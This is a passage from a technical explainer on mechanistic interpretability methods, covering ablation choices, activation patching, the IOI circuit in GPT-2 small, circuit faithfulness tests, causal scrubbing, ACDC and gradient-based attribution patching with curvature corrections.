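Zero ablation ranks the constant neuron above the neuron that carries the answer. The other methods give the constant neuron a score of zero because they replace 2.5 with 2.5. Only the counterfactual value reliably shows the full effect of the neuron that carries the answer. A value from a random prompt would show it about half the time and otherwise change nothing, so a researcher using random prompts has to average over many of them.

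Zero ablation needs no second prompt, but *reward-lens* (2026), which describes an interpretability library for models that score answers, recommends it only when no contrasting pair is available. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, but it can also be a value that the model never produces. For example, the second neuron is always +1 or −1, and its mean is 0. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites Chan and colleagues' argument that both zeros and means take a model too far from activations that could really occur. Optimal ablation at least rules out an unlucky choice of value as the cause of the damage.

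### Twelve neurons and ten capital cities

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something very like the constant neuron in a real model. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with about 600 million parameters, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the answer margin, which is the difference between the logits of the correct letter and the other letter.

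Yavuz zeroed each MLP neuron in two of the model's layers, one at a time and only at the last token of the prompt. For each question, Yavuz then chose the six neurons with the largest measured effect and the next six according to a gradient-based estimate. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test every one. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its members' separate effects (R² = 0.99), and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably. When Yavuz reworded the questions, the subsets kept nearly the same ranking. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, and still did after Yavuz swapped the two options. The group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten questions not used to choose it.

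Yavuz further tested whether the 12 neurons are used to recall capitals by replacing their activations with the values they took on other capital questions. If the neurons carried the answer, values from a question about another country should have disrupted it. The table gives the fall in the margin as a share of its original size.

| Replacement for the 12 activations | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
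| Zero | 27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Mean over other capital questions | 0% |

The activations hardly changed from one question to the next. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12, so zeroing changed them about 20 times as much as changing the question did. Activations that are nearly the same whichever country the question names can't carry much information about which capital is right. The neurons didn't seem to encode the correct letter, since replacing their activations with values from questions where the other letter was correct had no effect either.

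The group still matters, because zeroing it weakens the model's preference for the right answer. It probably acts through later components. If it only added a constant to the logit of "A", zeroing it would lower the margin when A is correct and raise it when B is correct. A signal that later layers use to compare the options would raise the margin in both cases.

Transfer to new questions did not show that the group carried the answer, because a constant signal that every question needs would transfer just as well. The random neurons were also a weak control. Yavuz had chosen the 12 neurons for their large effect when zeroed, so a larger effect than random neurons showed only that the model depended on them. Replacing their activations with values from other questions tested whether they carried the answer.

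The result has limits. All the questions had the same format, so swapping values between them cannot reveal information the questions share, such as that the prompt is about capitals or that the answer should be a letter. Swapping in values from a different task would test for this shared information. Yavuz intervened only at the last token and drew one random group per question. The work is also a single-author preprint that used 20 questions and a very small model. Yavuz found that values from other questions did disrupt the answer on questions that need two facts, in models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, so the capital-city result doesn't hold for every group of neurons found by zeroing.

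### Activations the model never produces

Using values from real prompts avoids the arbitrary choice of zero, but a patched run can still contain a combination of activations that no ordinary run does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two neurons whose activations, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin, so these two values never occur together in an ordinary run. The paper proves that patching single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

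In trained models, three common kinds of intervention all produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. This alone does not invalidate the experiments, because the unusual part of an activation is harmless if it lies in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. But the results can mislead if the unusual part triggers a computation that the model doesn't normally use and that happens to produce the expected answer.

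Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. Its input is a vector (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), and it assigns the input to class A if the sum of three units is above zero:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Each class has two ordinary inputs. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last row is not in the paper but follows from the same formulas.

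| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A inputs: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

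Both patches succeed. For the first B input, however, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the patch had engaged the network's usual way of recognising class A. For the second B input, the change comes from unit 1, which an ordinary A input also activates, although Grant and colleagues write as if the patch always worked through a normally inactive unit. The last row shows a similar problem with means. The network does not assign the average of its two class-A inputs to class A.

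Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can look harmless in one context and change the model's answer in another. They recommend that researchers repeat their interventions in several contexts and report how far the interventions depart from natural activations.

An intervention's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether its success is genuine. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, that stayed inactive on every test prompt. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on them and were therefore false successes. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for identifying the false successes. Chance is 0.5, so the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine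 ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can change the answer after a small intervention, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

Their own test forces MLP neurons downstream of the intervention back into the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer margin disappears. This worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 1.00. It did much worse on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual (0.39 to 0.70).

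In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no successful patch of a whole residual-stream vector that relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. For patches that added an average difference between classes, the rate was at most 0.2%. These results suggest that false successes caused by out-of-range neurons are rare, at least for simple grammatical tasks in models of this size. But at the same threshold, the test detected at most 2.6% of the false successes that Liu and Chen had planted using unusual combinations of ordinary values, so it would miss nearly all errors of that kind in an unmodified model.

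## Judging a whole circuit

Patching one head or one connection tests only part of an explanation. Someone who claims that a set of heads carries out a task also has to show that the set works on its own, that it includes everything the model uses for the task, and that every head in it contributes. Wang and colleagues set out these requirements along with their circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. That circuit has been the field's standard example ever since. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task, partly because the answer is a single token and earlier work on the circuit offers a comparison. The circuit is so well known that GPT-5 listed its main classes of heads in an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

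### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits using path patching, with replacement values from prompts that contain three unrelated names. They began with the paths from each head at the final position to the logits that don't pass through another head. Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name mover heads, lowered the logit difference most. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.) To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to.

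Wang and colleagues next looked at why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector at its own position with a key vector at every position it can draw from. They patched the routes into the name movers' queries and found four heads that matter, which they called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, the giver). When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

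The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues looked for heads that write useful information there. Some of these heads attend to the first "John". Others attend to the word after it, and depend on earlier heads to record what the previous word was. The table shows what each class does on the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

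| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it is "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal by matching the second "John" to the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the final position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
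| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to copy the name if the regular name movers are knocked out |

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. The resulting logit difference was roughly 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*, where *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for one indicating the recipient's position, and *t* is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the recipient's name. The position signal therefore has a larger effect than the name signal. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the giver's logit exceeded the recipient's by almost as much as the recipient's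 normally exceeds the giver's.

The circuit has 26 heads, or 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues put its size at 1.1% because they count each head at each token position separately. They left the MLP layers running in all their tests of the circuit and don't explain what those layers contribute. When they knocked out every MLP layer except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads don't fully explain how the model does the task.

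### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference. Let F(C) be the average when only the circuit C is intact and every other head has its mean output over prompts with three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap between the two:

gap = |F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

share recovered = F(C) / F(M) = 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%

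A circuit can pass this test and still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose two separate chains of heads, C₁ and C₂, form an OR gate, with a logit difference of 4 if either is intact and 0 if neither is. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure F(C₁) = 4, a perfect score. The researcher will see the omission only after knocking out C₁ in both the circuit and the model. The circuit then scores 0, while the model still scores 4 because of C₂.

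Completeness turns this check into a general requirement. For every set K of components in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model in the same way:

incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K ⊆ C

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. They also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's 0.46. One likely reason is that the simpler circuit omits some heads that help and others that hurt, so the errors partly cancel. But when they removed the same random sets or whole classes of heads from the simpler circuit and the full model, the model did much better, which quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

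The 26-head circuit did well on those two tests. It failed when Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time, at each step choosing the head with the largest effect from a random handful. Some of these sets gave an incompleteness of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. One set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the sets mix classes of head, they show that the circuit is incomplete but give little idea of what is missing.

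Minimality requires every component *v* to make a difference in at least some condition:

minimality score of *v* = |F(C \ (K ∪ {*v*})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for some K

The set K is necessary because of redundancy. In the example with two chains, removing a head from C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is intact, even though the head belongs in the circuit. Its effect appears only when C₂ is removed first. In the IOI circuit, removing head 8.10 after the other three S-inhibition heads lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a drop equal to 22% of the full model's 3.56. For one of the backup heads, the best comparison was 0.45 against 0.41, a difference of about 1% of the full model's value. Wang and colleagues count this as a nontrivial effect, but that is a low standard given that they could choose K separately for each head.

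### Causal scrubbing

These criteria test which components belong to a circuit, but not the explanation of what each one computes. If Wang and colleagues had labelled the duplicate token heads wrongly, the circuit would still recover 87%. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test the explanation too. A hypothesis about what a component computes implies that some of its activations are interchangeable, so a researcher can swap them and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

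In Redwood Research's main example, a network receives several numbers and should output "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and a later component combines the results. If an input starts with 5, the algorithm can replace A's activation with the one from an input that starts with 8, since both numbers are greater than 3. If an activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the algorithm can replace it with its value on any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, making as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, so one run can combine activations from many inputs. If performance falls, the hypothesis is missing something.

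To see what the method can detect, suppose that A and B really output only these two comparisons, and that each number is greater than 3 half the time. The unaltered network is always right.

| Hypothesis | Swaps it allows | Accuracy after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| A checks whether the first number is above 3, B the second | Between inputs with the same result for that check | 100% |
| A checks the first number, B is irrelevant | B's activation from any input | 75% |
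| A carries the exact first number, B the exact second | Only between inputs with the same number | 100% |

The second hypothesis fails because a quarter of the swaps change the answer. The first number is at most 3 half the time, and in half of those cases the new value of B differs from the old one. The third hypothesis is also false, since A carries much less information than the exact number, but it passes because it rules out the swaps that would have shown this. At the extreme, a hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows no meaningful swaps, so it always passes. The method also can't distinguish a component that checks "above 3" from one that checks "3 or below", because both hypotheses sort the inputs into the same two groups. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis, and suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and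 making it more specific as long as performance holds up.

The IOI results show how this would work on a real circuit. If the S-inhibition heads carried only the giver's name, swapping their outputs between prompts with the same giver in different positions should not change the logit difference. Wang and colleagues made such a swap, reversing the position signal and keeping the name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the hypothesis would fail.

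Redwood Research replaces a component's activation with a real one from another input, rather than with zeros or a mean, because calling a component irrelevant to a task means only that nothing in its activation on this particular input affects the answer. The model might still fail if the component were removed.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A recovery of 87% is hard to judge without a pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed three strict tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test compares the scores *s* that the model M and the circuit C get on individual prompts.

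- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should each do better than the other about equally often. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit passes unless the data contradict 0.4 < P(*s*(C) > *s*(M)) < 0.6.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is knocked out, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores. If they do, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.
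- **Minimality.** Removing a connection *e* changes the circuit's score by an average of δ(*e*) = E|*s*(C) − *s*(C \ {*e*})|. Shi and colleagues compare this with the effect of removing a connection from a random path that they have added to the circuit, and which they assume to be useless. A connection is unnecessary if its effect is not clearly larger than that of most random ones.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer, so the right circuit is known in advance. The other four come from trained models. Among these, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit predicts the next argument in the documentation of a Python function, and the greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

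| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, both programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (toy model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (toy model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Some circuits are far from minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about 50% in the greater-than circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

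The equivalence test depends only on which score is higher, not by how much, so its results mean less than they seem to. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt would fail, while one that is 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass, even though the first describes the model better. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence if the sample is small, since a circuit passes whenever the data are not strong enough to reject it. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a bad circuit for this reason.

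Another of their results is a reason not to judge a circuit only by the damage done when it is removed. For IOI and greater-than, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a counterfactual prompt did more damage than replacing the entire model's activations. This did not happen with zero ablation. Replacing only the circuit's activations leaves the rest of the model working from a different prompt, and this mismatch may itself do damage. Replacing every activation avoids the mismatch because it is equivalent to an ordinary run on the counterfactual prompt.

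### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues switched off the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then measured the same IOI circuit in several ways. Some methods gave a recovery above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Others gave a recovery below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

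| Change to the measurement | Effect on the recovered share |
|---|---|
| Keep only the listed connections, not whole heads | Higher |
| Replace with values from another prompt, not a mean | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean over more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that name the giver first | Higher than with the recipient first |
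| Average the percentages, not the logit differences | Higher |

The last change affects only the arithmetic, namely whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose that the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit recovers 100%, even though it matches the model on neither prompt. Calculated prompt by prompt, the shares are 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. On real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues measured a few individual shares in the tens of thousands of percent. Shares become this large when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, so that the denominator is close to zero.

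The first row of the table covers what it means to keep a component. If a researcher keeps a whole head, its output reaches every later component, including those with no listed connection to it. If the researcher keeps only the listed connections, the head's real output travels along those, and all other components receive an ablated version. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by keeping whole heads. When Miller and colleagues kept only the connections, at the listed token positions, the median recovery was well over 100%. They find this result worrying because their test matches the original claim best. The unlisted connections between the heads must have been lowering the logit difference on balance.

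Unlisted connections can also make a circuit look much better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic search to select the connections in circuits for a copying task, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, rather than only the selected ones, raised its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A score for whole components is therefore a poor test of a claim that lists connections, and it can be too high or too low.

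In other cases the right method depends on which task the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a Tracr model that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but swapping in values from another input leaves the information intact, so the circuit can omit it. Both circuits are correct, but only the first includes the part that works out the positions. Similarly, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if a researcher wants an IOI circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if the researcher only wants to know how the model chooses between the names.

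### Failures that averages hide

The average can be good even when the circuit fails badly on some prompts. To look for such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_model(token) · ln(p_model(token) / p_circuit(token))

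The divergence is 0 if the model and the circuit give identical distributions. If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of *d* means that the circuit gives that token a probability of *e*^(−*d*).

They tested each of three circuits on a million pairs of prompts. Each pair had a clean prompt and a second prompt that supplied the replacement activations. In the matched version, the second prompt differed only in the details that earlier researchers had varied, such as the names in IOI. In the mixed version, any two prompts for the same task could form a pair, so the place and the object could differ too.

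| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: worst | Mixed: mean | Mixed: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

If the full model were certain of the right name, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean a probability of about one in 7,000. The worst cases look like ordinary IOI prompts. In one, Jacob gives a necklace to someone after he and Stephen have had fun at a house. The full model's top prediction was "Stephen", while the circuit's was "Jacob" by a wide margin.

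uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involve romantic objects, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. Eight of the ten worst matched pairs that they list involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the eight objects in the dataset. Coincidence between the two prompts may explain some of the failures. In three of the ten pairs, including the one about Jacob, the replacement prompt happened to contain the giver's name as well, so the ablated components could have been supplying the wrong answer. The other seven need a different explanation.

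The results on mixed pairs come from a stricter test than Wang and colleagues' claim requires. In most of the worst mixed pairs, the circuit's top prediction was "them", which doesn't affect the logit difference between the two names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the test by arguing that nothing in the published explanation depends on the place or the object. Their objection is fair if the circuit is meant to explain everything the model does on these prompts, but less fair if it is only meant to explain how the model chooses between two names.

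The greater-than circuit did best here, and its top prediction was a valid year even in the worst cases. Yet it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. The results differ partly because a circuit can closely reproduce the model's output while containing many unnecessary connections, which measuring the output alone will not reveal.

### Random circuits, new prompts and individual results

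Comparing a circuit with random ones shows how much of its score any set of connections would achieve. Shi and colleagues built random circuits by adding random paths from the input to the output until they had the required number of connections. They drew 100 for each comparison and required strong evidence that the real circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of all circuits built this way. To meet that standard, it had to beat at least 96 of the 100.

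Random circuits of the same size are the natural starting point for comparison, but they are easy to beat, like the random neurons in Yavuz's experiment. Larger random circuits make the test harder. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed the strict tests, but they were more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary selections. This result is less surprising than it sounds, because if a task needs 30 particular connections, a random 90% of the model's connections will include all of them only about 4% of the time.

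Testing a circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it shows whether it explains the task or only the original examples. Putting new names in the old templates is a weak test because the sentences keep the same structure. Wang and colleagues tried a harder one. Their explanation implies that the model relies on only the giver's name being repeated, so they added a sentence that repeated the recipient's name, such as "Mary had a good day." The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the explanation, though they admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" in the new sentences, a behaviour that their analysis of the original prompts doesn't cover.

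Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on new inputs more systematically. They found each circuit using words from one range of frequencies in the training data, then tested it on words from the other ranges. The circuits had different connections but mostly worked on all the ranges, so their differences were not evidence of different mechanisms.

Results for individual prompts show whether an average hides errors that cancel or a few severe failures. A researcher can report the spread and the worst percentiles along with the mean. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many samples are needed to estimate those percentiles. With 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Pairs that reuse prompts don't provide the same assurance because they aren't independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made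 a million pairs by combining 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 replacements, so they count the pairs as 1,000 independent samples when calculating these bounds.

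## Automatic search and how well it does on known circuits

Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit by hand, deciding at each stage which paths to patch next. Automatic methods replace those decisions with a procedure that scores each connection in the model or tests the effect of removing it.

The obvious procedure is to patch each connection in turn, but even a small model has many connections. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the usual graph of GPT-2 small, whose 158 nodes are the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers, the token input and the logits. Each head has three inputs, because its query, key and value can draw on different earlier nodes. Counted this way, the model has 32,491 connections, or edges, so patching each one on 100 pairs of prompts takes about 3.2 million runs. Mueller and colleagues excluded from their benchmark any method that needed more than a week of computation. Patching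 every edge exactly was possible within that limit only for their two smallest models, GPT-2 small and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

### Removing edges greedily

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and removes edges as it goes.

1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Take the node nearest the output that the search has not yet examined.
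3. For each edge into that node, replace what the edge carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt, and run the model.
4. If the KL divergence from the full model's output rises by less than τ, leave the edge ablated for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next node, and continue until the search reaches the input.

ACDC still needs about one run per edge. It tests each edge in a graph from which it may have already removed others, so the order of testing can also affect the result. In the earlier OR gate, component C is active if either A or B is. If ACDC tests the edge from A first, ablating it changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. The edge from B is then essential, so ACDC keeps only the edge it tested last.

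The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.01, ACDC could remove 500 edges that each add 0.005 to the divergence, for a total of 2.5. If the full model were certain of its answer, the remaining circuit would give that answer a probability of 8%.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of every patch without carrying any of them out. Let *a* be a component's activation on the clean prompt and *a* + δ its activation on the counterfactual prompt. For a small change, calculus gives

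LD(*a* + δ) = LD(*a*) + δ · ∇LD + terms in δ² and higher, so the effect of the patch ≈ δ · ∇LD

where ∇LD is the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with each number in the activation. The procedure has three steps.

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit difference on the clean prompt. One backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, gives it for every activation in the model.
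3. For each component, multiply the change in activation by the gradient and add up the products.

Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (−1, 1.5) on the counterfactual, and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The change is (−3, 0.5), so the estimate is −3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −2. Patching this head should lower the logit difference from 4 to about 2.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. Path patching changes the input of a receiver R by o′_S − o_S, the difference between the sender's two outputs. EAP multiplies this difference by the gradient with respect to R's input:

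estimated effect of the edge from S to R = (o′_S − o_S) · ∂LD/∂x_R

EAP saves a lot of computing time. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that it scored all of GPT-2 small's edges on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one graphics processor, and Qwen2.5-0.5B's 179,749 edges in 5.9 seconds.

### When the gradient misleads

The gradient describes what happens near the clean activation, but a patch can move the activation a long way, so a gradient-based estimate of the patch's effect can be badly wrong. The softmax inside an attention head is one source of this error. Let *s* be the amount by which a name mover head's attention score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John". If the head ignores all other words, its weight on "Mary" is *w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). Suppose that the logit difference is 7*w* − 3 and that *s* is 6 on the clean prompt. The weight is then 0.998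 and the logit difference is nearly 4. If patching an earlier head changes *s* to −6, the logit difference falls to nearly −3.

Attribution patching misses nearly all of this effect. At *s* = 6 the softmax is saturated, meaning the weight *w* is so close to 1 that a small change in *s* hardly alters it. The gradient is 7*w*(1 − *w*) = 0.017, and multiplying it by the change of −12 in *s* gives an estimate of −0.21, whereas the true effect is −6.97.

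Integrated gradients, an older method for explaining a network's output, deals with this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the example, the gradients at *s* = 4.8, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and −4.8 average 0.586, which gives an estimate of −7.03. Mueller and colleagues test two five-step versions for edges, both called EAP-IG. One moves the input embeddings in steps from one prompt to the other and lets the model compute everything else. The other moves the activations themselves, one layer at a time, which takes more computation because the steps are repeated for each layer. Zhang and Wang point out that moving the input embeddings changes all the components at once, so an edge's score partly reflects changes elsewhere and does not estimate the effect of patching that edge alone.

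Estimates also go wrong when a component's effects cancel. Suppose patching a head lowers the logit difference by 3 directly but raises it by 2.5 through a later head, so the true effect is −0.5. If the estimate is correct for the direct path but 20% too high for the indirect one, the estimated effects are −3 and +3. The head then scores zero, and a search would discard it.

### Correcting for curvature

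Zhang and Wang analyse the terms that attribution patching leaves out. The largest is usually the second-order one:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Some earlier corrections used only the curvature at the patched component, such as the curvature of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network differed from this local curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore comes from how later layers respond to the patch.

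Their correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate. One extra backward pass gives the product Hδ without building the full matrix H. For large patches, they divide δ into several steps and apply the correction at each one. The softmax example shows why they use several steps.

| Estimate of the effect | Backward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | −0.21 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 2 | −1.44 |
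| Second-order correction, five steps | 10 | −6.94 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 5 | −7.03 |
| True effect | – | −6.97 |

A correction that is large relative to the original estimate also suggests that the estimate may be wrong. In the example, the ratio is about 6. In a test on Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged components whose ratio was above 0.3. The flagged components included 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The ratio can still be used to save computation. On GPT-2 small's IOI task, correcting only the components with ratios of at least 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

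To measure accuracy, they took the five heads with the largest true effects and divided the average error of the estimates by the range of true effects. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
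| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too slow |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

Correction improves the estimates a lot on IOI in most models but only a little on factual recall, where they are still far off. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction doubled the error because the patch was too large for a second-order formula. Across all attention heads, the correction reduced the typical error by 72 to 90%, but that error was already only 4 to 7%. Attribution patching without correction works for most heads but does worst on some of the most important ones.

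The results for integrated gradients suggest that curvature is not the only problem. When only one head's activation moves, as in this comparison, the estimate must approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. Yet on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. A numerical fault could explain this, as could a mismatch between what Zhang and Wang estimated and what they measured. The 10-step result also weakens their claim that the five-step correction beats integrated gradients with less than a third of the compute. They compare the correction's 18.0% error with the 35-step result, but 10 steps use the same compute as the correction and had a slightly lower error.

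Better estimates can still change which heads a search finds. When Zhang and Wang patched head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, it had the seventh-largest effect on IOI, at 0.77. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. Zhang and Wang call head 4.11 a duplicate token head, but in Wang and colleagues' circuit it is a previous token head.

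### Training a mask

The methods so far score edges one at a time. A learned mask considers many together. Each edge gets a number α between 0 and 1, and carries a mixture of its two values:

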